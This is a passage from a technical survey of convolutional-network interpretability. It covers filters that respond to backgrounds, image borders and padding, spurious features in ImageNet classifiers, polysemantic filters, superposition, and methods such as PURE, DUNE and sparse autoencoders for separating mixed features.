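| Total | 27 | 49 | 10 | 19 |

The share of conv5 filters with one of these four labels fell from 11 to 4 per cent. The pass mark does not explain the drop, because the counts at any score fell just as steeply. The late figure is close to the 3 per cent from the object-trained AlexNet, but this depends partly on which concepts are counted. Adding trees, mountains, sea, pavements, ceilings and floors raises the early count to 41 filters and the late count to 25.

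The filters keep their numbers between the two lists, so each one can be followed. Of the 27 early filters, nine kept their label, 13 fell below the pass mark and five passed with a new label. One changed from "sky" to "skyscraper" and another from "road" to "aeroplane", perhaps because aeroplanes in photographs often stand on tarmac. MIT CSAIL's late list also includes labels for horses, books and a stove, none of which passed early on.

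This network seems to have learned filters for large, uniform areas first and then adapted some of them to more specific things. That would make sense if uniform areas are easier to learn. But the two lists cover only one network, and when several concepts have similar scores, a filter's label can change even if the filter itself changes little.

### When the object is just outside the highlight

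A filter can look like a background filter when it is responding to the edge of a nearby object. Zhou and colleagues found that the region affecting a response in AlexNet's pooled conv5 output averages about 70 pixels across, with a spread of about 20. The highlight an annotator sees may be much smaller, especially if only its brightest point stands out.

Suppose the highlight is brightest on grass, 25 pixels from a cow's leg. The measured region extends about 35 pixels from its centre in each direction, so it includes part of the leg. An annotator would probably type "grass", but the filter may be responding to the line between the leg and the grass, or to the leg itself.

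If the filter responded just as strongly with the cow covered, its response would not depend on the cow. Another check is to alter a photograph so that the filter responds more strongly, and see what appears. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) shows one case where the highlight covered both a cougar and some wires. Strengthening the response made the wires more prominent, which suggested that the cougar was incidental.

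### When the filter responds to the edge of the picture

A filter can also respond to the border of the image, whatever the image shows. This is caused by padding, a frame of extra values around a layer's input. Without padding, a 3 × 3 filter would not fit at the outermost positions, and each layer's maps would be smaller than the previous layer's. Most networks pad with zeros.

The dark-to-light edge filter with columns of −1, 0 and 1 should give zero on an evenly white picture with a value of 10 everywhere. But at the left border, its first column falls on the padding, so each row gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 10) + (1 × 10) = 10 and the total is 30, the same as for a real edge. A filter that responded this way to the lower border could easily be mistaken for a road or grass filter, because the bottom of a photograph usually shows the ground.

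In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) came across the problem in a traffic-light detector built on MobileNet, a compact convolutional network. The detector found a light in one frame of a road scene and missed it in the next, although it was clearly visible in both. When they averaged the activation maps of individual filters over many scenes, one filter seemed to respond mainly to streets. But the average maps also contained straight lines that matched nothing in the scenes.

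Alsallakh and colleagues isolated the effect by giving the network a blank input. In the second layer, the average feature map was an even grey except along its one-pixel border. The disturbance grew thicker with each layer and eventually spread inwards as lines. The detector gave a traffic light in one of the affected bands a score of only 7 per cent, but shifting the picture up or down restored a high score. When the padding repeated the picture's own values, the detector found lights in those places too. The blank-input test could also show whether a supposed road filter still responds when there is no road.

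Two papers suggest that these effects reach well beyond the border. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) tested how well a small separate network could recover positions in the picture from VGG-16's activation maps. The small network did much worse when VGG-16 had no zero padding. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) found that boundary effects influence all regions of the input and can help or harm depending on the task.

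Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, counted the filters that specialise in the border. For each filter, they compared the responses along each border with an equal number of its strongest and weakest responses elsewhere. They counted a filter if the two sets differed by at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network | Border filters | Share of filters examined |
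| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 81 | 2.0% |
| MobileNetV3 | 138 | 2.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 58 | 1.7% |

These shares are about as large as the share of background names in AlexNet, so even a few mix-ups could distort a count of background filters. The shares also depend on the threshold, and lowering it to 0.4 more than doubles the number of filters in ResNet-50, from 81 to 193. The lower border was the most common target, with 32 of the 81 filters in ResNet-50 and 24 of the 58 in GoogLeNet.

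People may notice some of these cases. In the bird study by Hamidi-Haines and colleagues, annotators left some maps unnamed because the highlights followed the edge of the picture. A filter that always highlighted grass along the bottom of the picture would be harder to notice.

### What single filters add to a class score

Singla and Feizi's *Salient ImageNet* links individual filters to the classifier's decisions. They studied the 2,048 features in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, each of which is the average of one filter's activation map. The network adds up these features, each multiplied by a weight, to get the score for a class. The importance of a feature for a class is therefore simple to calculate:

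importance = (average value on images that the network assigns to the class) × (weight for that class)

A feature with an average value of 2 and a weight of 0.3 adds an average of 0.6 to the score. Singla and Feizi took the five most important features for each of 232 ImageNet classes, giving 1,160 class-feature pairs. For each pair, five Mechanical Turk workers saw highlighted versions of the five images that activated the feature most strongly, and versions altered to activate it further. The workers judged whether the feature responded to the main object, separate objects or the background.

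A feature counted as "core" if most workers chose the main object, and as "spurious" if most chose one of the other two answers. Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs (14 per cent) to be spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one such pair. For three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seat belt), all five features were spurious. Spurious features were more common in fourth and fifth place than in the top three, so the features that contributed most were somewhat more often core.

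*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of 5,000 pairs (13 per cent) spurious, and 357 classes had at least one such pair.

These figures do not measure the share of background filters, because the "spurious" totals combine surroundings with separate objects, such as the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. The features were also the most important ones for each class, not a sample of the whole layer.

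Singla and Feizi also used an unusual network, a ResNet-50 trained on images deliberately altered to mislead it, because its features are easier for people to interpret. This kind of training seems to increase reliance on the background, as Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, found for ResNets. An ordinary ResNet-50 might therefore have fewer spurious features among its most important ones.

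Singla and Feizi tested ordinary networks by altering images rather than filters. For each pair of class and feature, they took the 65 training images of the class with the strongest responses and added random noise to the highlighted region. A standard ResNet-50 recognised drakes, or male ducks, with 95.4 per cent accuracy. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, cut this by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on core regions, such as the bird's head, cut it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. This comparison is lenient, because a single weak core feature is enough to satisfy it.

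Across all classes, adding noise to spurious regions lowered accuracy about as much as adding it to core regions in ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2 and two versions of EfficientNet, a newer convolutional network. This suggests that these networks use the surroundings, but it does not show that they use the filters that marked out the regions, because those filters belong to a different network.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues intervened on the filters themselves, but only on border filters. In an ordinary ResNet-50, they replaced the zero padding of the 81 border filters with a reflection of the picture's values. This changed the total probability the network gave to a class by more than 7 per cent for 37 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The probability rose for 12 of these classes, 11 of them animals, and fell for 25, including drums, tents and backpacks. The same change to 81 other filters, chosen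 at random from the same layers, had much less effect.

However, the network's top class changed for only 67 of the 5,000 validation images that the replacement affected most. The border filters contribute to class probabilities but rarely determine which class ranks first.

### Swapping the background behind the object

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) measured how much whole networks rely on backgrounds. In *Noise or Signal*, they cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. They sorted the pictures into nine broad classes, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, so random guessing would be right about 11 per cent of the time.

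Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background, which could lower accuracy regardless of what the new background shows. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared two sets of pasted pictures. They pasted an insect onto the background of another insect picture in one set, and onto a background from a random class in the other. The difference in accuracy between the sets is due to the information in the background.

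For a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy was 82.3 per cent with backgrounds from the same class and 76.3 per cent with random ones, a gap of 6 points. MobileNetV3 had a gap of 13.6 points, the largest among the ImageNet networks. Networks trained on only the nine broad classes relied on backgrounds more, with gaps of about 13 to 22 points. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and more training images had no noticeable effect.

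They also trained networks on backgrounds alone. These networks classified ordinary photographs correctly 40 to 50 per cent of the time, so the backgrounds contain a good deal of useful information. Zhu, Xie and Yuille had found in 2017 that AlexNet could classify some pictures with the object blacked out. But the networks trained on full ImageNet photographs scored only 12 to 21 per cent on backgrounds alone, close to guessing. The background seems to influence their answers without being enough to determine them.

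The paper also reports that a network trained on the nine classes needed the background for about 35 per cent of images, meaning that it recognised the full photograph but not the same object on a random background. Pasting itself probably caused some of those failures. With the right choice of background, the network could misclassify 87.5 per cent of objects, but this is a worst case because only one background out of a large collection has to cause an error. The most misleading insect background caused it to misclassify 52 per cent of the objects that were not insects.

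### Noise on the object or around it

Moayeri and colleagues compared a wider range of networks. Their collection, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes, with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. They added noise either inside or outside the outline and recorded the accuracy in each case. Since some networks cope with any noise better than others, they divided the difference by the largest difference possible at that average accuracy:

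relative foreground sensitivity = (B − F) / (2 × the smaller of m and 1 − m)

B is the accuracy with noise on the background, F is the accuracy with noise on the object, and m is their average. If a network scores 80 per cent with a noisy background and 60 per cent with a noisy object, m is 0.7 and the result is 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.33. Positive values mean that the object matters more than the background.

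On average, noise on the object harmed classification more than noise on the background, but this varied greatly by class. Across networks of similar size, background noise was often more harmful for ships. The regions that most influenced the answer included water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. Contrastive training, in which a network learns to match related images or to match images with texts, also made networks relatively more sensitive to the background.

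Heat maps of influential regions overlapped with the objects about equally well in all the networks, even though the noise tests showed large differences between them. A heat map that highlights the object is therefore weak evidence that a network ignores the background.

### Backgrounds in current classifiers

Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, tested 40 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. Li pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and limited the classifiers' answers to those eight object names. The table shows how many percentage points a background changed the average accuracy of 20 of the classifiers, compared with the same objects on plain grey.

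| Object | Sky | Grass | Sea | Building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aeroplane | −5.5 | −44.1 | −36.5 | −51.3 |
| Truck | −0.5 | −18.9 | −21.4 | −6.5 |
| Car | −12.1 | −18.9 | −9.4 | −14.6 |
| Dog | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −2.1 |

The background hardly affects the classifiers' accuracy on dogs. On aeroplanes, they lose little accuracy against the sky but half of it against buildings, as one would expect if they relied on familiar surroundings. Cars do not fit this pattern, because the classifiers lose less accuracy on them against the sea than against grass or buildings, where people see cars far more often. Some of the loss may therefore come from visual clutter, or from backgrounds that count as evidence for another class, rather than from the absence of the usual surroundings.

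Li used these 20 classifiers to find the hardest way of pairing each kind of object with a different background, then tested the other 20 on that pairing with new photographs. Among the 14 that classified pasted images well in general, average accuracy was 50.3 per cent for random pairings and 43.7 per cent for the hardest one. Aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea accounted for most of the difference. After Li removed those four labels, the hardest remaining pairing still lowered accuracy, but the result was too uncertain to meet the study's standard.

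Backgrounds also mislead some newer kinds of classifier. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) tested CLIP on video frames that showed a person doing one action against a background from a different action. CLIP predicted the background's action 15.1 per cent of the time and the person's own action 4.3 per cent of the time. SigLIP2, a more recent network of the same type, gave similar results.

*How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026) found that classifiers made from image generators are especially sensitive to changes in the background. These classifiers try to reconstruct a picture from each candidate description and choose the description with the smallest error. The error is summed over all pixels, so a large background can contribute more to it than the object does.

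### Useful evidence that can stop being true

Using the background can be reasonable. Water makes a ship more likely, and people use context too, especially when an object is blurred or distorted. Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet networks tended to be better at classifying backgrounds alone and lost less accuracy when the background was misleading. Moayeri and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing spurious features lowered accuracy and affected some groups more than others. Even sensitivity to the border can be useful when the framing never changes, as in retinal scans or footage from a fixed camera.

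The opposing argument is that such evidence is only as good as the match between the training pictures and the pictures the classifier is later used on. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives an example with Waterbirds, an artificial collection of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto water or land. In 95 per cent of the training pictures, the bird matches the background. The other 240 show landbirds on water or waterbirds on land.

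An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on the full collection was right 93.6 per cent of the time overall, and 74.9 per cent of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 mismatched pictures from training, these figures fell to 68.4 and 33.4 per cent. With only two possible answers, 33.4 per cent is worse than guessing, so the network must often have followed the background instead of the bird.

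Large general-purpose networks that had not been trained on the collection also performed poorly. CLIP scored 31.5 per cent on its worst combination. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, scored 70.6 per cent despite instructions to ignore the background. Some of these errors may not come from the background, since "waterbird" is a less familiar category than "duck" or "gull".

Roder and Schweighofer's remedy is to cut out the birds automatically, fill in the holes and paste the birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds during training. Their ResNet-50 then reached 95.1 per cent accuracy overall, although none of the original training pictures had a bird and background that disagreed. Training on random backgrounds can lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. When Xiao and colleagues tried it, their network's accuracy on pictures with random backgrounds rose by 17.3 points, but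 it did worse than an ordinary network on unaltered pictures, where the background would have helped.

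## Why do some filters respond to several unrelated things, and can they be separated?

One conv5 filter in an AlexNet was labelled "wheel" on cars, "leg" on cows and "paw" on cats. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a comparable filter in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Both filters look polysemantic, but different labels are weak evidence of this because the things labelled may share a feature that people overlook. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suspected that the wheels, legs and paws do. If they are right, the filter only needs a better label, but if it detects several unrelated things, researchers would have to divide it because no single label will fit.

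### Mixed responses or one shared feature

Olah and colleagues generated synthetic images for their filter. The images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a subtle pattern common to all three, which suggests that the filter responds to several features.

Another test looks at the filters in the previous layer. Suppose that a filter takes its input from three earlier filters, which detect fur, chrome and edges, with weights of 2, 3 and 1. The earlier filters give 4, 0 and 2 for a picture of a cat, and 0, 3 and 1 for a picture of a car. Multiplying each value by its weight gives these contributions:

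| Picture | Fur | Chrome | Edges | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Car | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The filter's response is 10 for both the cat and the car, so the activation map doesn't distinguish them, but the contributions from earlier filters do. Cosine similarity measures how closely the proportions of the two lists of contributions match. It is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if no earlier filter contributes to both responses. Here it is 0.03. If the filter had been detecting bright discs, in the cat's eyes and the car's headlights, the same earlier filters would have produced both responses and the similarity would be close to 1.

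In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) applied this test to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They looked for filters that, for two or more classes, contributed more than 3 per cent of the class's score in at least three-quarters of its training images. For each filter, they averaged the previous layer's contributions over the images of each class, and called the filter polysemantic if the similarity between two classes' averages was below 0.5.

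They chose the cut-off of 0.5 by hand, after comparing the similarities with WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Almost all the pairs of classes below 0.5 had names with very different meanings. Filter 1660, for example, responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, which have a similarity of 0.47. With a slightly lower cut-off, clocks and cauliflowers would have counted as one shared feature.

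The test also covers only unusually influential filters. The layer has 2,048 filters, so the average filter contributes about 0.05 per cent of the score, a sixtieth of what the test requires. The paper does not report how many filters passed.

Comparing a filter's inputs from the previous layer can also show that it is less mixed than it seems. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) describes a ResNet-50 filter that responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in separate groups, but the contributions from the previous layer are similar for both, and Dreyer and colleagues think the filter detects triangular shapes.

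However, two things that activate a filter through different inputs may still be related. A wheel is round from the side but narrow and upright from the front, so a good wheel filter might rely on different earlier filters for the two views. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues did not compare the inputs of their wheel, leg and paw filter, so it could still be either kind.

### Filters chosen for many concepts, or for none

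Most labelling studies start with a filter and look for a concept that matches it. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) started with the concepts in Broden, the set of annotated pictures behind Network Dissection, and looked for the filter in each AlexNet layer that best detected each concept. They used two tasks, marking the concept's pixels (682 concepts) and detecting whether the concept was anywhere in the picture (1,189 concepts).

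The concepts were spread very unevenly across the filters. In conv1, about 15 per cent of the filters were each the best choice for at least 20 concepts in the pixel task, where the average was 10.7, and about 15 per cent for at least 30 in the whole-picture task, where the average was 18.6. These averages imply that conv1 had 64 filters in this version of AlexNet, so 15 per cent is about ten filters. Several filters in the other layers were also the best choice for this many concepts.

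At the other extreme, a substantial portion of the filters in every layer were never the best choice for any concept, except in conv1 on the pixel task. Even random choices would leave some filters without a concept. Assigning 682 concepts at random to conv5's 256 filters would leave about 18 with none, and assigning 1,189 would leave two or three.

A filter chosen for several concepts isn't necessarily polysemantic. Every concept had to be assigned to some filter, even if the best one detected it badly, so a simple colour filter in conv1 could be assigned dozens of objects that often have that colour. Some concepts are also related. Conv5 filter 66 responds to sheep, horses and cows, and Fong and Vedaldi describe it as a filter for the torsos of such animals. A filter that was never chosen isn't necessarily useless either, because it could be the second-best detector of many things.

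Fong and Vedaldi also trained weighted combinations of all the filters in a layer. In conv5, the combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 76 per cent of concepts in the pixel task and 88 per cent in the whole-picture task. The exceptions were mostly concepts with few training pictures, or very small objects. In the whole-picture task, accuracy stopped improving at about 15 filters for scenes and about 50 for most other types of concept. Information about a typical concept is therefore spread over many filters, each of which carries information about many concepts.

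### Superposition

One proposed reason that some filters respond to several unrelated things is a shortage of filters. Fong and Vedaldi point out that a layer usually has far fewer filters than the number of concepts needed to interpret a complicated scene. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has filters by giving them overlapping directions, where a direction is a particular combination of filter values.

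Take a layer with two filters and three features: cats, cars and boats. The network could assign each feature a pair of values, one for each filter:

- cat: (0.5, 0.87)
- car: (0.5, −0.87)
- boat: (−1, 0)

These directions are 120 degrees apart when drawn as arrows from a central point. When a picture contains several features, the stored pair is the sum of their pairs. To test for a feature, the next layer multiplies each number in the stored pair by the matching number in the feature's own pair, adds the two products and replaces a negative result with zero. For a picture of a cat, the reading for "cat" is (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87) = 1. The reading for "car" is (0.5 × 0.5) − (0.87 × 0.87) = −0.5, which becomes zero.

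| Picture contains | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Reading for cat | Reading for car | Reading for boat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present at a time, two filters can store three features perfectly. An annotator looking only at filter 1 would see it respond equally to cats and cars, and would call it polysemantic. Features that appear together interfere with each other. If a cat and a car are both present, each registers at half strength, and if all three features are present, they cancel out.

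How much this matters depends on how often the features occur together. If each of the three features appears independently in 1 per cent of pictures, only about 1 per cent of the pictures with at least one feature have more than one. If each appears in half of all pictures, the share is 57 per cent.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer dimensions and then recover them. The networks stored only the most important features when features were common, but when features were rare, they stored more features than there were dimensions, in regular arrangements such as triangles and pentagons.

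Real filters differ from this example because their activation maps cannot be negative. The ReLU also acts on each filter separately, which favors lining features up with single filters during training. This is consistent with the finding that randomly mixing conv5 maps destroys most of their matches with nameable concepts.

The evidence for superposition in real image classifiers is mostly indirect. The most suggestive case, from *Zoom In*, is an InceptionV1 layer with a filter that detects cars and seemingly nothing else. In the next layer, the car feature is spread over several filters that mainly detect dogs. The network had already isolated cars, so the mixing is not just a failure to tell them apart from dogs. Cars and dogs seldom fill the same part of a photograph, which would keep interference low. But this is a single example, and it does not establish that the layer holds more features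 than filters.

Mixed filters can also occur when a layer has enough filters for its features. A layer with two filters and only two features could store cats as (0.71, 0.71) and cars as (0.71, −0.71). Filter 1 again responds to both, but the two directions are at right angles, so the next layer can read either feature without interference. Hesse and colleagues list this as a separate possible cause. To distinguish it from superposition, researchers would have to count the features in a layer, and there is no agreed way to do that.

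### Sharing by chance

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, propose that features can end up sharing a filter even when there are enough filters for each to have its own. Training starts from random weights, so each feature begins with a slightly stronger connection to some filters than to others. If training also favours having few filters active at once, the strongest connection grows while the others shrink, until the feature depends on one filter. Two features can start with their strongest connection to the same filter, and both may then stay there.

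The expected number of such coincidences follows from the same arithmetic as shared birthdays. If n features each settle on one of m filters at random, the expected number of pairs that share a filter is

n(n − 1) / 2m

With 100 features and 1,000 filters, that is 9,900 / 2,000, or about five pairs, although some 900 filters have no feature at all.

Lecomte and colleagues support this explanation with theory and with experiments on small networks trained on artificial features. Their results show that polysemantic filters can arise without superposition, but not how many of those in a real classifier did. Sharing caused by a shortage of filters should disappear once a layer has enough of them, while sharing by chance should only become gradually rarer as layers grow.

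The existing comparisons don't settle the question. Widening AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 filters greatly increased the number of distinct concepts found, but the researchers counted labels, not mixed filters. Dreyer and colleagues found signs of less polysemanticity in the 512 filters of ResNet-34's final layer than in the 2,048 of ResNet-101's. If both networks had learned the same number of features, either explanation would predict the opposite. But the larger network may have learned more features, and Dreyer and colleagues left a proper comparison for later work.

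### Grouping a filter's top images

The simplest way to separate a mixed filter is to sort its top images into groups. O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, did this for filters in a late layer of Inception-v3, which has 2,048 filters. For each filter, they:

1. took the 100 images that activated it most, out of 130 photographs from each ImageNet category
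2. described each image by the average response of all 2,048 filters in the layer
3. merged images with similar descriptions into groups, and stopped when the groups were more than a set distance apart
4. removed outliers and discarded groups of fewer than five images
5. averaged the descriptions in each remaining group

Each average is a direction, a set of weights for combining all 2,048 filters. Researchers can find the images that activate it most strongly, or generate synthetic ones, as they would for a single filter.

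Filter 35 responded to apples and to sports scenes, and three of its top images showed a net-like pattern. The method produced one direction for apples and another for sports. A synthetic image for the whole filter was unintelligible, while the apple direction produced round shapes with an apple's stem hollow and the sports direction produced large green squares like playing fields. But the method removed 48 of the 100 top images as outliers or members of small groups, so the two directions do not account for them.

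O'Mahony and colleagues tested directions from the first eight filters on eight people, three of them specialists. In each of four questions, the participants had to find an image that belonged to a different direction, and all answered correctly. They also agreed with 97 per cent of the suggested labels. But the test was small and used only each direction's top images.

The number of groups also depends on the distance at which merging stops. Filter 1 responds to underwater scenes. A short distance splits these into scuba divers and general scenes such as coral, while a longer one keeps them together. O'Mahony and colleagues report that most of the filters they analysed in this layer were polysemantic to some degree, but they would have counted fewer as polysemantic with a longer distance.

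Describing an image by the whole layer's responses causes another problem, because the description includes things the filter ignores. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-101 filter that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its top images also show aeroplanes or boats, so the descriptions differ even though the filter is responding to the same thing.

### Splitting a filter by its inputs

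Dreyer and colleagues' method, PURE, avoids this by grouping top images by what drives the filter. For each of the filter's top 100 images, PURE calculates how much every filter in the previous layer contributed. It then sorts the 100 lists into a chosen number of groups, usually two. In the example with fur and chrome, the cat pictures would form one group and the car pictures the other.

To judge the groups, the researchers cropped each image to the region that mattered to the filter and used CLIP to measure how alike the crops were. PURE separated the images better than O'Mahony and colleagues' method, which groups images by the whole layer's responses. This was true in all three networks they tested (ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101), whether the images were split into two, three, four or five groups.

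PURE separated one ResNet-50 filter's responses into printed letters and orcas, and another's into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. Such clear mixtures seem to be a minority. Sorting each filter's top images into two groups made the images within each group markedly more alike for only a few hundred of the layer's 2,048 filters. But when Dreyer and colleagues picked five filters at random, three looked polysemantic, and one of those seemed to respond to three features. Five filters are too few to estimate the proportion, but the result suggests that a few hundred may be an undercount.

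CLIP is also an imperfect measure of how well a method separates a filter's responses. A method would score higher for separating the toy windmills from the dogs' ears, although the filter apparently responds to the same triangles in both. In other cases, PURE produced questionable groups because several top images came from one class, such as lacewings, and had almost identical contributions.

PURE sorts images but leaves the network as it is, so there is no separate "orca" filter for researchers to visualise or switch off. Hesse and colleagues create such filters by editing the weights. In the earlier example, they would make three copies of the filter:

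- a cat copy without the chrome connection, with weights of 2, 0 and 1
- a car copy without the fur connection, with weights of 0, 3 and 1
- a leftover copy with only the edge connection, with weights of 0, 0 and 1

The cat and car copies both include the edges, so the network adds those two copies and subtracts the leftover one. For the cat picture, this gives the original response, 10 + 2 − 2 = 10, and the network's answers do not change.

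Hesse and colleagues measured the copies' responses to new images for every filter that had passed their test. On images of the first class, the matching copy averaged 114 per cent of the original filter's response and the other copy −9 per cent. On images of the second class, the corresponding averages were 125 and −21 per cent. The leftover copy's response stayed close to zero. The method separates the two concepts well, but it handles only two at a time and needs class labels to find them.

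Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *DUNE*, removed these restrictions. Their program collects the positions in many pictures where the filter responds most strongly and groups them by their contributions from the previous layer. It does not need labels, and it works out the number of groups from the data. It then creates one subfilter per group and shares out the original filter's connections. If a connection matters clearly more to one group, that group's subfilter receives all of its weight, and several groups can share a connection that matters to all of them. If there is no clear winner, every subfilter receives an equal part. The edge connection in the example would be split in half:

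| | Fur weight | Chrome weight | Edge weight | Response to cat | Response to car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat subfilter | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.5 |
| Car subfilter | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 9.5 |
| Sum | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The subfilters' weights in each column add up to the original weight, so their responses add up to the original response for any picture. The network has to add these responses before it applies the ReLU. Otherwise, the ReLU would erase a negative response from one subfilter that should have cancelled part of another's positive response.

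Bağcı and colleagues tested DUNE mainly on DINOv2, a vision transformer. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average similarity among the images that most activated a unit rose from 36 for the original units to 65 for the subunits. They also chose the single concept that best described each unit and checked how well it predicted the unit's responses to new images. The average correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.34. Splitting the weights into random groups gave only 36 and 0.13, so the improvement did not come just from having more units. Classification accuracy stayed at 84.3 per cent, as the method guarantees.

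In one version of the experiment, the program split 673 of DINOv2's 768 units, a far higher share than the few hundred of 2,048 in ResNet-50. This difference is not evidence that DINOv2 is more polysemantic, because the researchers set the minimum group size, and a smaller minimum produces more subunits. They also grouped each unit's 400,000 strongest responses instead of its top 100, which makes secondary features more likely to appear.

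DUNE works on one filter at a time, so it may produce 20 car subfilters, each with a fragment of the feature, if superposition has spread a car feature over 20 filters. Bağcı and colleagues acknowledge this redundancy and suggest removing duplicates, but the remaining subfilters would then no longer add up exactly.

### Rewriting the whole layer

A sparse autoencoder looks for features across all the filters in a layer at once. It is a second network that converts the layer's values into a longer list of features and then converts the features back:

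z = f(A(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is the list of filter values at one position, z is the list of features, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. A and D are grids of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and f is a function such as the ReLU. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most of the features at zero. In the example with cats, cars and boats, x has two values and z would have three. A successful autoencoder would rewrite the pair (0.5, 0.87) as "cat 1, car 0, boat 0".

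The reconstruction is approximate, and researchers measure its accuracy with R², the share of the variation in the layer's values that it reproduces. Bağcı and colleagues compared DUNE with four kinds of sparse autoencoder on ConvNeXtV2, a convolutional classifier from 2023. For the ranking in the table, three AI models that can interpret images voted on which units had the more coherent top images. A rank of 1 is best.

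| Method | Rank | Similarity of top images | Correlation with one concept | Accuracy | R² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original filters | 6 | 9.9 | 0.18 | 86.74% | 100% |
| DUNE | 4 | 32.7 | 0.19 | 86.74% | 100% |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 1 | 25.7 | 0.30 | 86.70% | 84.8% |
| Matching Pursuit autoencoder | 2 | 30.4 | 0.33 | 86.69% | 84.0% |
| Matryoshka autoencoder | 3 | 23.4 | 0.27 | 86.67% | 84.4% |
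| Archetypal autoencoder | 5 | 17.4 | 0.19 | 86.66% | 73.9% |

DUNE's subfilters had the most similar top images, but a single concept predicted their responses hardly any better than those of the original filters. Three of the autoencoders did much better on that measure and in the ranking. DUNE's advantage on DINOv2 therefore did not fully carry over to this convolutional network.

Even at the best correlation, 0.33, one concept accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in a typical feature's responses, though some of the rest is noise in the estimates of where the concept appears. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce 15 to 26 per cent of the variation in the layer. Accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points, so most of what they lost seems to matter little for choosing the right category.

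The features can also change from one training run to the next. Bağcı and colleagues trained each autoencoder on DINOv2 three times, using the same data but different random starting weights, and matched the features across runs. The average similarity ranged from 13 per cent for the basic design to 87 per cent for the Archetypal one, which is meant to be stable. Repeated runs of DUNE reached 92 per cent. It is hard to argue that a feature found in only one run is a basic component of the network.

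A study from September 2026 examined whether features from vision autoencoders are interpretable at all. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained three kinds of autoencoder on three vision transformers and three image collections, making 27 combinations. They adapted a test from research on language models:

1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have an AI model write a caption for each square.
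2. Give a language model the captions for five of a feature's top images, along with the feature's response to each square, and ask what the feature detects.
3. Give the language model captions for five other top images and five random ones, and ask it to predict the feature's responses from its own explanation.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual responses.

They also calculated a monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are. Averaging their published results over the nine combinations for each kind of autoencoder gives:

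| Autoencoder | Features active at once | R² | Monosemanticity score | Prediction from explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic | 50% | 0.96 | 0.040 | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.94 | 0.022 | 0.08 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.8% | 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.35 |

All three reproduced the layer well but had low interpretability scores. Matching Pursuit had the most predictable features but the lowest monosemanticity score, and the two measures did not correlate over all 27 combinations. A claim that one autoencoder is more interpretable than another can therefore depend on the measure used.

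Chiaburu and colleagues checked the prediction test against people, using two features that seemed to detect branches and water. Sixteen participants worked out what each feature detected and predicted its responses to new images. Their accuracy on individual images correlated with the language model's at 0.62, but with only 14 usable images, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The participants averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, below the language model's 0.66 and 0.88.

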